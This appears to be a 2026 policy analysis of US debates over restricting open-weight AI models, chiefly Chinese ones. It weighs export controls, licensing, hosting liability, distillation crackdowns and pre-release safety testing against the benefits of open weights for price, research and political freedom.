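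In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, went further than the NTIA by encouraging open-weight models. The plan argued that open models could become the global standard in business and research, so the United States should want them to be American. It left the decision to publish with each developer.

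### The dispute of July 2026

Some officials were trying to restrict Chinese models even while the Action Plan encouraged open ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts from 2025:

| Proposal | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Cut off American access unless the government grants a licence |
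| Issue an executive order on hosting | Make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches |
| Write supply-chain rules | Use existing Commerce Department powers against Chinese open models |
| Publish a security advisory | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models |

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the release of Kimi K3 that month revived the idea. Just Security lists further proposals, including a ban on Chinese models in government systems and a declaration of national emergency that would let the president restrict commercial dealings involving those models.

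The administration also accused Chinese developers of theft. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote a memo about foreign companies exploiting American models, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). In July officials accused Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table".

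Nvidia organised the industry's reply, the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The list of signatories grew for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Who had signed |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic |
| 25–26 July | OpenAI and Google joined |
| 28 July | 77 organisations, including SpaceX but not Amazon or Anthropic |
| August | Amazon had joined, and the list included Sakana AI and Arcee AI |
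| September | More than 230 organisations |

The weekend dates come from Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the count of 77 from ComplexDiscovery, and the September figure from Lawfare. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

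The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The letter defends open weights in general and, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, never mentions China, while officials were mostly concerned with Chinese models. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. But one of Axios's sources said leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models every three to five months.

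### From August to December

The administration backed away from broad restrictions. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that after the outcry the administration concentrated on making American models more competitive. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open-weight models are exempt for now but could face review if their capabilities increase sharply.

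The White House did not plan to publish the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's August list of 15 critical technologies omitted open-weight AI.

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published on 24 July, Uren (2026) thought it nearly certain that some Chinese companies would be put on the Entity List to protect American investment in AI. *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (IANS, 2026) reports that the restrictions announced in November, which covered seven companies including an Alibaba subsidiary, were instead imposed because of a risk that advanced computing equipment would reach unauthorised users. They did not target Qwen's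 weights, and in early December Americans could still legally download Chinese models.

### The case for limits

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, which is a good reason to delay release if the risk is uncertain and testing will soon reduce the uncertainty. It is a poor reason to wait indefinitely, because users miss out on the model's benefits every month and further testing eventually reveals little. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 achieved much of the benefit of waiting without a law requiring it.

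People who want limits also point out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, as users have already done with thousands of published models. A safety test for an open-weight model should therefore measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, not just whether it refuses.

Finally, capabilities are rising, so the uneventful release of earlier models is little evidence about what will happen with the next ones. The expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations was most worried about open-weight models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which can hack into companies autonomously. Kimi K3 fell far short of the leading US models in July's joint British and American evaluation. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind on hacking, one could match the US models' July results in early 2027. The case for limits on cyber grounds therefore depends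 more on future models than on those already released.

### The case against limits

Open weights keep prices down. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can host a published model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A ban would reduce that competition. Nvidia, which sells chips to the hosts, has a commercial interest in this debate, and so do companies that would lose customers to open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

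Restrictions would make models harder for researchers to study, as well as more expensive to use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since scientists can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. For example, Wang and colleagues could not have built their merged Qwen2.5 models through an API, because merging requires direct access to the weights.

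A third objection concerns political freedom. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions pass through a company's servers, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. A downloaded model avoids both problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of activists.

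Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents activists need. An activist who rents a larger open-weight model has to trust the hosting company instead of OpenAI or Anthropic, so only people with good hardware of their own get the full privacy benefit of open weights. The privacy argument is strongest for models that fit on a gaming card or a powerful laptop. Restricting only the largest models would still allow the release of these smaller ones, although developers could lose access to the larger models they distil them from.

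Nvidia's letter also argues that open weights improve security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and more people can look for flaws. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Amodei replies that wide access could just as easily favour attackers. He says a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even in the best case. Software companies can sometimes distribute a fix within days, so the letter's argument is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons.

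### How much risk a release adds

The NTIA's question about added risk is still the right one, but critics of restrictions sometimes draw too much from it. They argue that blocking a release achieves little if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. A simple formula shows what follows. Let h be the harm per month that a release adds to what people could do anyway, b the benefit per month that it adds, and m the number of months until comparable weights appear elsewhere:

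net gain from blocking the release = (h − b) × m

If a rival will publish in three months, blocking the release prevents only three months of added harm and gives up only three months of added benefit. A shorter gap makes the decision less important, but the better choice still depends on whether the added harm is larger than the added benefit.

The formula leaves out some effects of delay. Defenders can use three months to fix flaws that the model would have helped attackers find, which makes blocking more worthwhile. But people who adopt the rival's model may never switch back. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks this effect is decisive because developers would build the next generation of software on Chinese models, much as they built the internet on Linux. However, leading base models are replaced quickly, which is evidence against such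 a lasting effect.

Estimating h also requires care about what counts as available. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. The Next Web argues that Anthropic was making the same case the industry letter made a month later, that restricting one capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules.

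The comparison is only partly fair because GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can watch for abuse and cut off an attacker. A published model with the same abilities would add risk because nobody could do that. How much risk it adds depends on how often companies catch attackers, which the July evaluation did not measure.

For a typical merge of small models, h is probably close to zero, because anyone can already download the parent models. A government that wanted to reduce catastrophic risk would gain little by restricting these merges first.

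### Anthropic's proposals and Masnick's criticism

Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks it hardly matters whether such a government publishes the weights. He is also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a ban on business use wouldn't help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposes three other measures:

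1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Masnick writes in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He considers distillation a form of learning from other people's results, like reading, and calls it hypocritical for a company that trained on pirated books to object. He reports that people he spoke to doubted Moonshot AI could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been available only briefly.

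Masnick is right that the first two measures would weaken open-weight models. Amodei himself says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. An effective crackdown would lengthen that lag and give small teams that merge Chinese models weaker models to start from. But officials object mainly to fraudulent accounts and evasion of access rules, so comparing distillation with reading doesn't settle the matter. A government could punish those while leaving ordinary distillation legal.

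The criticism is weaker against mandatory testing. Amodei would apply the tests to closed models too, including Anthropic's, and he welcomes proposals that exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Fixed testing costs would still be a greater burden for a small developer near the exemption threshold than for Anthropic.

### Paying for safer open models

Two proposals would use money or legal privileges to encourage more American open-weight models instead of restricting Chinese ones. Hedlin argues that banning open weights would give China the global market without making anyone safer. If both countries published frontier models, they could also agree on safety standards more easily, because each would be giving up something comparable.

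Hedlin wants the government to promise payment, perhaps tens of billions of dollars, for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay developers only on delivery. Government agencies would also favour open-weight models when they need customised ones, and closed laboratories could sell the right to distil their models. Ten billion dollars would cover about 60 years' rent on the 10,000 chips that Lambert wants for an open laboratory. The safety standard is the harder part, because nobody has yet shown how to build general refusals that a determined user can't remove. A standard based on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data would be easier to meet.

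The leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. Under a proposal the Manhattan Institute published in October, laboratories that claim the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. According to the proposal, developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular.

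A release schedule would help people who merge models plan which base to fine-tune, because they would know that a successor would come from the same company. But a model that fails its risk evaluation would break the schedule, and a laboratory could meet its obligation with a model too large for a small team to use. The trade also works only if laboratories want the exemption enough to accept the obligation.

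### Outright bans

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answers depend largely on which activity the ban covers.

A ban on publishing weights would bind only developers in the country that passed it. A ban on downloading would be nearly impossible to enforce, as Tom's Hardware argues about Chinese models. A seven-billion-weight model quantized to four bits takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. A ban on commercial use could work against large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but those companies are unlikely to carry out attacks, and their customers would pay higher prices. Brookings compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars and warns that other countries could retaliate.

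A team that merges models would need to know whether a ban on Chinese models covered derivatives. Every ordinary merge of Qwen fine-tunes contains the whole Qwen base, so the ban would be easy to avoid if it left derivatives out. A ban that covered them would apply to most new language-model derivatives and many of the large models that American companies publish. Many models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model, so a cautious business might reject any merge whose maker couldn't prove its ancestry.

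### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send restricted products abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

The June order against Anthropic shows that government restrictions can affect people they don't target, even when the models are hosted. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

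Published weights are hard to regulate. A licensing rule would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access, according to an article in Just Security. Large companies could afford these checks, but a hobbyist who gives away a merged model could not, and would probably stop publishing if the rule covered derivatives. Export controls do little about domestic misuse, according to the same article.

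The Entity List may not cover downloads. It mainly restricts what people may supply to a listed company, and someone who downloads Qwen supplies nothing to Alibaba. Listing Alibaba could still deter American companies from using Qwen, and cloud providers that deal directly with Alibaba would have more to lose than a student who downloads the model.

Chips are easier to control because they are physical, expensive and hard to copy. The November restrictions fit this approach, and their burden falls mostly on chip sellers and Chinese developers. Small teams would feel the effects only later, if Alibaba had fewer chips for pretraining the next small Qwen model. Chip controls affect open and closed Chinese models alike, so they are a poor tool for anyone who objects only to publishing weights.

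### Licensing and free speech

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission to publish weights. In the United States this raises the question of whether weights are speech, because courts there are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was unconstitutional, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

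Weights are a harder case than source code, because training produces them and no person can read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections against film censorship in 1965: the censor must decide quickly and prove that a ban is justified, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly.

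These protections would help a small team, which doesn't have the money for a long wait or a lawsuit, but they wouldn't make it practical to license every derivative. At Hugging Face's 2026 growth rate of about 2,500 models a day, a 60-day wait for each decision would leave about 150,000 applications pending at any time.

Requiring a licence to release merged models would achieve little while their parent models remained available. Anyone who has the parents can rebuild a merge from its short mergekit recipe, so a hobbyist refused a licence for the weights could publish the recipe instead. The recipe also looks much more like protected speech than 14 gigabytes of weights do.

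### Duties on hosting platforms

Governments could instead regulate the companies that distribute or run models. According to an article in Truth on the Market, firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. This argument is more convincing for a cloud company, which runs the model and can cut off a customer, than for a repository, which only stores the files.

The executive order that officials considered in 2025 would have made hosts liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. A large cloud company might insure itself or test each popular model, but refusing to host an obscure merge with ten users would be cheaper. Liability could therefore remove small teams' models even if no official had judged them dangerous.

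A repository that spent ten minutes reviewing each of 2,500 new models a day would need more than 400 hours of work daily, or about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. According to Gladstein, the largest repository, Hugging Face, now belongs to Nvidia, which could afford that many reviewers. A volunteer-run site could not, so tighter rules might leave small teams dependent on a repository owned by the main supplier of AI chips. Dangerous models could meanwhile move to sites in other countries.

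A narrower duty on model repositories would be less burdensome. Repositories could keep samples of each model's weights to trace its descendants, and warn the developers of those descendants when someone finds a flaw in a parent model. Both tasks can be largely automated.

### Tests before release

Testing before release addresses the irreversibility of publication more directly, because the developer still controls every copy. The White House framework exempts open-weight models, although testing before release matters most for them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea but that there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which developers may release a model more openly if they can demonstrate that it is safe.

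American officials may need a new law to make testing compulsory. On a Lawfare podcast in May 2026, the former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require it. A federal bill, GAAIA, would make large frontier developers write risk management frameworks and set up a testing system that an analyst at the Cato Institute calls "pseudo-independent". Who chooses the testers matters a great deal if a failed test can keep a competitor's model off the market.

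No American law can make a Chinese developer submit a model before publishing it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Until testing is global, the American government can test foreign models only after their release, as it did with Kimi K3. Those tests still help businesses and defenders.

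Developers of the most capable base models would pay for the tests, and their users would wait a few weeks longer for new models. A team merging seven-billion-parameter models would not have to submit them for testing if the threshold depended on dangerous capability. The team might lose access to a large base model that failed, but it would get test results for those that passed, which it could not have produced itself. The threshold would need regular review, because small models can now do things that only the largest could do two years ago.
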